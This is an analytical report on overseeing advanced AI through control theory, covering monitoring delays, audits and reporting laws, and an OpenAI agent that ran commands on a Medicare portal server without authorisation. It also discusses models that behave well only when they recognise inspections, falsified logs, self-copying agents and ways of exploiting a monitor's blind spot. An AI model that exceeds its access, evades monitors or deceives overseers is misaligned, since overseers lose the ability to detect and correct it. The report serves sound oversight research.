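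The public documents describe everyday safeguards such as monitoring and code review in some detail. They also describe mechanisms that limit what agents can access and which commands they can run, but not who writes or updates the rules for these mechanisms. This omission matters because reviewers check one change at a time, so a year of small exceptions could give agents far more access than anyone intended, even if every exception looked reasonable.

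The documents also fail to identify who assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, who reports incidents to the authorities, and who can pause a model after losing confidence in it. They do authorise senior safety staff to let employees use a model before its audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model but nobody who can reduce it. This slightly overstates the gap, because their own table allows the executive safety officer to restrict deployment. The gap is limited to models that are already running when doubts arise.

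These findings are the firmest in the study because anyone can check them against the documents. However, they cover only what companies publish, and a company may have assigned a responsibility internally without announcing it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps. It scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The policies often left unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

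This support is useful but not fully independent, because one of Carlucci's co-authors is affiliated with SaferAI, the organisation behind the scores. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Their results predate the version of Anthropic's policy that Carlucci and colleagues used.

### Correct commands that come too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduced the company to three controllers: the coding agent, the software engineer who uses it, and a safety and security team. They examined seven control actions, such as stopping the agent or changing its permissions, and found 22 ways these could be unsafe.

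In one of them, the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, and the command works, but the agent has already produced harmful output. The alert may have waited in a queue or been lost among routine messages, or approval may have taken too long. Other software may also have used the harmful code before the agent stopped. This can happen without any component breaking, as on the Washington state ferries.

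Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in March 2026 published documents describing monitoring that examines an agent's work after a session ends. Where the documents specify a delay before human review, it is around 30 minutes. Some agents work for hours or a whole day without a break. If an agent works for eight hours and review follows half an hour later, a harmful action in the first hour goes unreviewed for at least seven and a half hours. Cutting the half-hour delay to five minutes would shorten that wait by about 5%.

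The company would do better to check work in progress or to hold back its effects until the check is complete. Code review already does this for changes to the shared codebase, but agents can immediately run any command on an approved list. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a company slow its agents down or hold back their output whenever monitoring cannot keep up.

The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 explanations for the unsafe actions and a second copy of the model to group them into about 30 types. They reviewed the output, but warn that the model may have skewed which dangers they considered. The method therefore risks a problem similar to one of the study's own eight hazards, safety criteria influenced by the system under evaluation. A list that people had drawn up without the model would have been a useful check.

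### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), models work as a set of connected activities to identify how normal variation in several of them could combine to cause harm. Carlucci and colleagues used it to find four ways well-designed safeguards could lose their effect.

The first is gradual drift. As agents produce more code, staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and spend less time on each review. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of problems. One problem in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each check's miss rate doubles to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. If the checks also start to miss the same problems, up to one in five could get through.

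This kind of drift is easy to overlook because nothing goes wrong for a long time. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, recommend regular audits of how well controls work and a formal review whenever someone changes the system.

A new model can suddenly cause the same mismatch. Staff have adjusted the monitoring and review rules to the old model's behaviour, and the new model may behave differently. Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military aircraft. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

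The third danger arises in code review. An agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to look for confirmation of it. Carlucci and colleagues believe this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The feedback is distorted much like ChatGPT's user ratings, because the system under review influences the person who judges it.

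The fourth is a reinforcing loop. Agents read the company's existing code before they write more, so they end up reading their own earlier work. Over time, they also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to decide what is normal. An agent's systematic mistake can therefore become part of the standard for judging later work.

How far this goes depends on the loop gain. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 2% of new files by itself, and this rate rises by 0.8 percentage points for every percentage point of existing files that already contain the mistake. As new files replace old ones, the share with the mistake approaches

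2% / (1 − 0.8) = 10%

If the gain were 1 or more, the mistake would spread to every file unless reviewers or other tests stopped it. Carlucci and colleagues describe the loop but have no data to estimate its gain.

These four patterns are hypotheses, because FRAM requires observations of how people actually work and the analysts had only descriptions of how companies intend the work to go. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job well, so it is a poor fit for an agent that deliberately works against its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

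### The control structure from agent to regulator

Carlucci and colleagues end their model at the company's boundary, although they discuss laws and audits that cross it. The table below lists their controllers from the lowest level to the highest and adds the bodies outside the company.

| Level | What it controls or checks | Feedback it receives | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The company's code | Existing code and tests | Distorted, as agents write more of both |
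| Development team | The agent and its code changes | New code with the agent's explanation | Distorted by the explanation |
| Safety and security team | Running agents and incidents | Alerts, summaries and staff reports | Late, and distorted if software alone selects what people see |
| Safety board | Major safety decisions | No channel stated | Missing from the public record |
| Management | Where and how widely the company uses a model | No channel stated | Missing from the public record |
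| Auditor | Whether the safeguards work | Company documents | Missing data on daily operation |
| Regulator | Compliance with the law | Safety policies, risk summaries and incident reports | Late for incidents, with no regular data on whether safeguards still work |

An auditor usually cannot order a company to change anything, so it belongs to the feedback channel more than to the chain of command. The safety board's position is less clear, because the reconstructed concept mentions board-level oversight and advisory committees but none of the 21 control relationships includes an action by them. A board that could demand changes but got all its information from management would have a similar problem to a police department that knew only what its patrols found.

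The regulator receives documents that describe the safeguards, and these could remain accurate while the safeguards lose their effect. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend regular figures on

- how much agent activity the company monitors,
- how long it takes to intervene after an alert,
- how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer,
- how good the reviews are, judged from a sample, and
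- how many exceptions to the access rules exist, and how old they are.

Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the study proposes that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could be a government AI safety institute or a private contractor.

The review sample would be most informative if the auditor chose it at random and checked the code without the agent's explanation. Neither the monitoring software nor the agent would then affect which changes the auditor saw, so the sample would include changes that the software never flagged. It would be as independent a source of information as residents' calls are in the urn model of policing. As in the surveillance case, though, a sample of practical size would reveal common faults much sooner than rare ones.

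## How information about advanced AI reaches the institutions that oversee it

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody in Australia appears to have noticed until OpenAI told the government in September. The government's only source of feedback on the agent's behaviour was the company that had built it.

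### The breach of the Medicare portal

The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

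The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, and the public learned of it 97 days later.

| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia has OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
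| Ministers know, but the public does not | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

The first stage ended because of a different incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI came across the breach while reviewing old agent runs, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

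Kwon gave two reasons for the second stage. OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone, and it treated the breach as a technical matter for technical staff, as he explained in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email therefore went to an inbox for security tips from the public, although better channels existed. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week earlier. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

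The third stage was the government's delay. Services Australia's security staff opened the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, after an adviser to the responsible minister suggested telling it, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". The day before, Services Australia's head of information security had written that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The agency had taken the portal offline three days earlier, so it had less reason to keep the vulnerability secret from attackers.

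The portal had stayed open until then, 88 days after the break-in, and anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that attackers now exploit a vulnerability about ten hours after someone detects it, compared with two and a half years in the past.

Delay also leaves an overseer with an outdated process model. Suppose, for illustration, that some ability of AI agents doubled every four months. It would grow by a factor of 2^(83/122), or about 1.6, in the 83 days before OpenAI's email arrived. A government that based its safeguards on the June incident would then be preparing for a noticeably weaker agent than the one it faced. Stale information also makes a strong correction riskier, as it does for someone running a boiler by hand.

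### What a legal deadline would have changed

Three sets of rules give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*) allows 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to the announcement Governor Kathy Hochul's office made when she signed it in December 2025.

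The table applies each deadline to the Medicare case, assuming that the rule covered it and that OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| EU code | 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| None (what happened) | – | 10 September | 83 |

Even the strictest rule would have removed less than a third of the delay, because all three deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, and 54 days had already passed by then. Such a deadline can even reward a company for looking less carefully, since a developer that never reviews its agents' logs is less likely to find incidents it would have to report. To shorten the first stage, a rule would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

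Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it should not. Such an alarm catches only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought to include. By its own account, OpenAI had informed the government of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. This is about one fortieth of the delay in the Medicare case, but it is a single incident.

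The rules might not have covered the Medicare breach at all. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury,
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage,
- a loss of control that causes death or injury, and
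- a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

No public information about the breach fits this list. The EU code has a broader category for cyberattacks, but the code is voluntary. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in its commentary, *EU AI Act*, that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments. Reports under the EU code go to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities in the EU. Services Australia needed to close a hole in its server, and a duty to notify victims would have helped it do so more than any of these duties to inform a regulator.

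The EU code deals well with OpenAI's wish to establish the facts first. The initial report needs only a basic account of the incident, the harm and the response, and the company may state what it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The root-cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days of the resolution. Kwon now accepts that partial information is better than silence.

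On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". The third recommendation, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes, is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The government has not said how long that time would be, but it plans some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. This would offset part of companies' incentive not to look for incidents.

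### When the model rates its own share of the work

OpenAI is still searching for other incidents in about 50 petabytes of records. No staff could read that much, so its AI models help with the review. If the models tend to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, it will be missing from the results, and the company may conclude that it is rare.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how far AI has taken over the company's own research and development. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August under human supervision, a level it labels AL4, up from less than 1% in February. A government would want to know this figure because automated research could speed up AI development and leave less time to respond. But the figure relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models, as the company acknowledges.

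A simple formula shows why this matters. Let s be the true share of work that Claude leads, h the probability that the rater recognises such work, and f the probability that it wrongly counts other work as led by Claude. The reported share is then

s · h + (1 − s) · f

If the true share is 20%, h is 95% and f is 9%, the index is 26%. It is also 26% if the true share is 30%, h is 80% and f is 3%. Readers cannot tell from the index which case they are looking at, and only a check against better ratings can establish h and f.

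A constant error rate of 9% cannot explain the growth since February. A rater that wrongly counted 9% of other work as led by Claude would have produced a figure of around 9% in February, even if Claude had led nothing, but the reported figure was below 1%. A change of rater could explain part of the growth if a newer model applied a looser standard to the August work. Ruling this out would require rating the work of both months again with the same rater.

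The index also does not measure how much faster research has become. Suppose the tasks follow one another, the work that Claude leads takes no time, and people do the other 74% at their old speed. Research would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude may also help with work that people lead, or lower, because supervision takes time.

For an independent check, an outsider would need to draw a random sample from a complete list of the company's research tasks. Human raters would then judge each sampled task from the original code, messages and logs, without seeing Claude's summary or rating. About 300 tasks would be enough to estimate a share near 26% to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. At least two people should rate each task independently, because "leading" is a matter of judgement and the raters may disagree with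 each other as much as with the model. The company would still control the list, so the outsider would also need a way to look for work missing from it.

OpenAI has reported that the reasoning GPT-6 Astra writes out as it works toward an answer is harder to monitor than before. This weakens another channel that human overseers rely on.

### Gradual disempowerment

Better information helps only if the institution that receives it still has reason to act in people's interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove much of that reason without any AI system seizing power or any sudden disaster.

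"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed people to run them. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can work slowly, leave or refuse an order. Rulers who want to keep them have to treat them at least tolerably well, even where nobody can vote.

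AI could weaken this second kind of pressure by doing the work in place of people. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a state's revenue. If a tenth of its workers go on strike, it loses 6% of its revenue while they are out. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, and taxes on wages supply only 10% of revenue, the same strike costs the state 1%. The workers have the same grievances and legal rights, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them.

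Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI even if their leaders would prefer not to. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply loses business to one that does not, and a ministry that insists on human analysts may fall behind its counterparts abroad. Companies that have grown rich through AI can also spend more on lobbying, which may bring laws that favour further automation. In control terms this is a reinforcing loop, because each loss of influence makes it harder for people to prevent the next. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end with people permanently losing control of the systems they depend on.

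One objection is that people can keep power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and shareholders control companies where they have never worked. If law and property are enough, AI could do nearly all the work while people still gave the orders. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rights need someone to enforce them. Pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The two sides therefore disagree about how long legal rights would last once those in power no longer needed the people who hold those rights, and there is no close historical precedent.

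A second objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. This would make the loss of influence easier to notice, but each company or country might still have a reason to automate before its rivals, so people would also need a way to make and enforce agreements.

The historical premise is also open to doubt. Slave owners depended on the labour of people they treated terribly, so dependence does not guarantee decent treatment. It gives workers leverage only if they can bear the consequences of withholding their work. This weakens the claim that needing people has kept institutions responsive, but it doesn't imply that institutions would behave better if they needed nobody.

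*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a conceptual argument and does not estimate the loop's gain. Its claim of irreversibility is the hardest to test, because the early stages would look like ordinary automation. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have over important systems, which would at least provide a feedback channel.

### Officials who use AI and developers who advise on rules

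Officials already use AI widely, though most known examples are modest. One Australian government agency has made Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to all its staff, according to a statement collected by ANU Cybernetics. iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff* reports that about 300 staff at the veterans' affairs department were testing a chatbot built on an OpenAI model in late 2025. The tool searches published policy, has no access to veterans' records and makes no decisions. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI has also held a workshop for Australian public servants on using its tools.

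The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that helped Services Australia investigate the Medicare breach, is closer to being an overseer that depends on what it oversees. The agency considers AI a threat, but it used AI tools to compile its annual report on cyber threats, according to *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle.

All this is evidence of use, not dependence. A department depends on AI when it could no longer do its job without it, for instance because the staff who knew how have left. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires the department to become less responsive to the public. Researchers could look for dependence by switching a tool off for a week and measuring what happens to the work. Detecting a loss of responsiveness would require evidence over many years, such as whether complaints and elections still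 change what the department does.

Developers' influence on regulation is better documented. In February, US health officials invited technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to a meeting on chatbots for patients, to help the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shape future guidance. The invitation went out in a private chat room, according to *Trump Health Officials Have Been Consulting AI Executives in a Private Chatroom*, a KFF Health News investigation carried by Truthout. Representatives of at least 35 industry organisations attended. The meeting did not appear on the FDA's public calendar, and officials did not invite the public. Legal experts said the chat room resembled a federal advisory panel, which must by law work in the open.

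Regulators have to consult developers, who know the most about their own systems. But a regulator's process model of the technology may then come mainly from companies with an interest in light regulation. If patients or independent researchers had known about the FDA meeting, they could have corrected one-sided claims there. Australia's committee heard OpenAI and Anthropic in public, in the same week as artists, unions, academics and safety organisations. Both companies supported mandatory incident reporting and asked for changes to copyright law to encourage local data centres and AI training. Rights holders argued against these changes.

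Some Australian security agencies have called for the country to let firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models there, so that the government gains "access and influence" over leading systems. A data centre in Australia could well give the government leverage over its owner. The company could also gain leverage over the government if the country came to rely on the investment and the company threatened to leave.

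The Medicare case is evidence against a strong version of the disempowerment argument, at least for now. The government announced a new regulator 47 days after the public learned of the breach, even though it wants investment from the companies to be regulated. Public pressure still worked in a country where officials use AI every day. However, parliament has not yet passed the law, and the government has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons.

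### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Several channels that opened or took shape in 2026 would give outsiders more information about AI laboratories. They differ mainly in whether the recipient can act on it.

| Channel | Who reports what | Who can act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers send California summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state, which can seek civil penalties if a developer breaks the law | In force since January 2026 |
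| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The company, and a government if the evaluators are free to inform one | Pledges from September 2026 |
| White House accord | An external auditor examines a company's internal controls | The company and its board | Signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Australian regulator | Developers report incidents, and the AI Safety Institute tests models | The regulator, through penalties | Bill expected in early 2027 |

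Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the laboratory could see ordinary work as it happens instead of waiting a long time for a report, and the company would find it harder to choose what outsiders see. Like journalists embedded in army units, however, evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. If they need the company's permission to publish, or the company can dismiss them at will, they act as a sensor only for the laboratory.

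The White House accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it, though it would risk its reputation and the president's displeasure. The accord partly overlaps with the EU code, which already calls for signatories to have a board committee on risk and a senior risk officer who does not also run research or product development.

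Auditors are only useful if they are competent and independent. A public register can set minimum qualifications, and the Australian Computer Society has asked the government for clear requirements of this kind. A register does less to make auditors independent if each company still picks and pays its own, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and charge the companies.

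Illinois chose annual audits in 2026. A yearly check suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a model, but it is too slow for the models themselves. A fault that appears at a random moment between two audits is six months old on average when the auditor arrives, and an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. California's quarterly summaries shorten the interval to three months, in which the same ability would grow by a factor of about 1.7. But developers write those summaries themselves, and SB 53 lets them propose a different schedule if they consider it reasonable.

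## Which parts of the analysis carry over to the oversight of advanced AI

A regulator that audits AI laboratories is a controller in the same sense as a police department that sends out patrols. The table lists both with the other cases. Drift here means a gradual movement away from the target that no single decision explains.

| Controller | Controlled process | Feedback channel | Fault | Behaviour | Remedy |
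|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police department with a forecasting program | Crime in each district | Crimes that patrols find | Distorted, because patrols find crime where the program sends them | Lock-in if crime rates are equal, otherwise runaway | Weight each find by the chance of a patrol there, and count residents' reports separately |
| Recommender feed | Users' attention and tastes | Clicks and likes | Fairly accurate for engagement, which is a substitute target | Runaway to the extremes in models, a small one-way shift in a trial on X | Guarantee exposure to other material, and measure harmful content directly |
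| Lender | Loans and repayments | Repayment records | Missing for refused applicants | Lock-in | Lend to a random sample of them |
| OpenAI, when it updates ChatGPT | The chatbot's answers | Users' ratings | Distorted, because answers influence the people who rate them | Drift towards flattery | Test for sycophancy before release |
| An AI laboratory's safety team | Coding agents | Alerts and the agents' explanations | Late and distorted | Drift, as a hypothesis | Hold back output until someone checks it, and review a random sample |
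| Government | AI developers | The developers' own reports | Late or missing | Drift, if safeguards fall behind the technology | Require monitoring as well as reporting, and send in outside evaluators |

Researchers have run simulations or experiments on the first four loops, but the evidence for the last two rows is weaker and rests mostly on published documents, expert judgement and one well-documented breach. Any lesson drawn from patrols or loans and applied to AI laboratories is therefore an analogy, and it holds only if the conditions behind the original result also hold there.

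### Inspections that follow past findings

The problem that what a system observes depends on how it acts carries over almost unchanged. Suppose a regulator inspects two AI developers, and an inspection finds a serious fault 11% of the time at developer A and 10% at developer B. If the regulator divides its inspections in proportion to the faults it has found so far at each developer, A's share approaches 100%, as in the policing urn with inspectors in place of patrols. Dividing inspections in proportion to the fault rates would give A 52%.

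The regulator might try to fix this by assigning a tenth of its inspections by coin toss. Let x be A's share of the faults on record. A's share of the inspections is then s = 0.05 + 0.9x, and the record settles when A's share of the new faults equals its share of the old ones:

x = 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

Combining the two equations gives s² + 0.05s − 0.5 = 0, so s is about 0.68. The same calculation works for other amounts of randomness.

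| Random share of inspections | A's long-run share, with all findings pooled |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 52% |

Making a tenth of inspections random stops the runaway but leaves A's share of inspections 16 percentage points too high. The error remains because the regulator still counts the findings from its targeted inspections as if it had inspected both developers equally. In the random inspections alone, the regulator finds faults at A and the other developer in the ratio 11 to 10, so counting only those faults gives A the correct 52%. The regulator can also use all its findings if it divides each developer's faults by that developer's share of the inspections.

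Both repairs need more data than a regulator is likely to have when fault rates are this close. Telling 11% from 10% at 95% confidence would typically take about 7,200 random inspections of each developer, compared with about 100 to tell 20% from 10%.

The runaway would also be extremely slow, as it was for two districts with nearly equal crime. The starting record would affect inspections much sooner. If A accounts for nine of the first ten faults, perhaps because of one bad month, it gets 90% of the inspections from then on. Developer B then has less reason to keep its fault rate at 10%, and the regulator would probably learn of any change from whistleblowers or incident reports, which correspond to residents' calls to the police.

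### Checks that the system can recognise

Random sampling carries over only partly, because it assumes that the subject behaves the same inside and outside the sample. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a borrower who gets a loan by lottery does not know about the lottery. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitors among the capabilities that could enable a loss of control.

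Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of its ordinary tasks, recognises an inspection with probability q, and behaves well whenever it does. Inspectors then observe a rate of

5% × (1 − q)

which is 1% if q is 0.8. Neither more inspections nor reweighting would correct that figure.

Inspectors can avoid part of the problem by choosing which tasks to review after the work is finished. A model cannot react to a choice that has not yet been made, and if any task might be reviewed, a model acting to avoid detection has a reason to behave well in all of them. But this requires complete and accurate logs. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that applies the ideas of Leveson's book of the same title to advanced AI, points out that false log entries would keep a company from seeing what its own system is doing. An agent that copied itself to computers elsewhere would escape the logs altogether.

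Reweighting also needs known sampling probabilities, as it did for police patrols. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by chance while reviewing old agent runs for another reason, and nobody knows how likely that was. Reweighting therefore can't turn a count of such discoveries into an estimate of how many breaches occur.

### Delay, gain and accidents that are final

The lesson about delay carries over, but without exact limits. For the thermostat, an equation gives the strongest correction that is safe when feedback is delayed by a given time. No one can write that equation for the AI industry, but an overseer can still compare the time a harm takes to become irreversible with the time needed to notice it, decide and act. If the overseer needs longer, even the strongest correction arrives too late.

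Leveson warns, in a passage the essay quotes, that standards can take years to develop or change and may lag behind the technology. A government that cannot shorten this delay can at least prefer measures that are easy to reverse, because these do less damage if the problem has changed by the time they take effect.

Calculations of a loop's stability do not carry over. Suppose overseers measure some deviation, such as the share of agent-written code that nobody has properly reviewed, with a random error of about 10% in each reading. After one trip round the loop the reading is unchanged, which suggests a gain of 1, but with the measurement error the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.76 to 1.32. After five trips, the deviation would have shrunk to a quarter of its original size at the lower value, or grown to four times that size at the upper one.

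If the gain stayed constant, comparing the first reading with one taken five trips later would narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.06. But a laboratory that introduces a new model after every trip may change the gain each time, so more readings do not improve its estimate. The convergence theorem for retrained credit models similarly assumes that people's reactions to a given model follow a fixed rule.

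Long-run averages are not enough to establish safety when a single failure cannot be undone. In the credit example, approval rates settled at a predictable level because the lender readmitted a fifth of excluded borrowers each year. An irreversible accident allows no such recovery, so a good average in the years before it does not make up for it. An accident with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening within 50 years.

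A lender can also afford to make 35 test loans to learn a repayment rate, but overseers of advanced AI can't deliberately cause catastrophes to learn how often they happen. They can count near misses and blocked attempts instead, but then they have to guess how closely these are related to the accident they fear.

### When the overseen party acts on the overseer

Unlike a room regulated by a thermostat, an AI system might try to mislead its controller. According to the essay, AI systems could in principle act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control them, either at someone's direction or in pursuit of their own goals. Its examples include propaganda aimed at voters, lobbying, sabotage of safety research and the theft of access rights. Automating research could weaken oversight even without hostile intent, because a laboratory with fewer human researchers has fewer potential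 whistleblowers.

This changes what counts as a good safeguard. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions and misses the rest because of one blind spot. If harmful actions are accidents, one in a hundred gets through, but a system that has found the blind spot can get through every time. The essay therefore treats oversight partly as a security problem, though it also expects AI to help overseers with tasks such as forecasting and tracing the source of AI activity.

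Influence on the target is harder to detect than an attack on a sensor. Suppose the law tolerates one serious incident a year and a developer has three. The developer can reduce the measured error to zero by preventing two incidents or by persuading legislators to tolerate three. A regulator that watches only the measured error would see no difference.

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausible goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. A public that no longer chooses its own goals has therefore lost part of its control, even if institutions meet every target. By the same definition, people could keep control over the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. They could also lose that control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

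### The law of requisite variety

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, appear in arguments about whether people can control highly capable AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), for example, cites both. One is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956.

Variety is the number of possibilities that one can tell apart, often measured in bits, so that eight possibilities are 3 bits. Assume that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The law then states that

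variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

If a controller has two responses (1 bit) to eight possible disturbances (3 bits), at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain possible. It needs at least eight responses to reduce them to one. A controller that always does the same thing has zero variety and, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) notes, leaves outcomes at least as varied as the disturbances.

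Ashby's law of requisite variety can expose a weakness in an oversight institution. For example, a safety board might meet four times a year and only be able to let a project continue or pause it. Its four decisions can distinguish at most 16 courses of action. If safety depended on choosing the right one of 1,000 configurations, the board would need ten such decisions, which would take two and a half years. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's general point that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed "its capacity as a channel for variety".

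Some writers draw much stronger conclusions. *The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially while human cognitive variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) presents a generalisation in which an effective controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. Taken literally, this would mean that a thermostat could not control a room's temperature, because the air in the room is far more complex than the thermostat's switch.

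These conclusions leave out the assumption about fixed responses. A lift's emergency brake stops the car whether the cable snapped or the motor ran too fast, without anyone having to identify the cause. One response turns many disturbances into the same acceptable outcome. Similarly, cutting off an agent's network access blocks every attack that needs the network, including attacks nobody has imagined. Overseers need a different response only for situations that call for different treatment, and there may be far fewer of these than things an AI system can do.

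The law is no reason for reassurance about more capable systems either, because it applies to a given list of disturbances. A capable system might add one that the overseers cannot counter, such as a way to keep its network access after they revoke it. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. A government that has the legal power to halt a model but would never use it has less variety in practice than its legal powers would give it.

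*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law more cautiously. It argues that a single audit cannot be the only check on agents that keep producing new behaviour, and presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. *The CASE Framework* also proposes sensible remedies, such as automated triage and sending only exceptional cases to people, which reduce the number of situations people have to tell apart.

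### The good regulator theorem

The other result, a theorem from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the title were accurate, people might have to understand an AI system thoroughly before they could control it.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system and a regulator jointly determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system.

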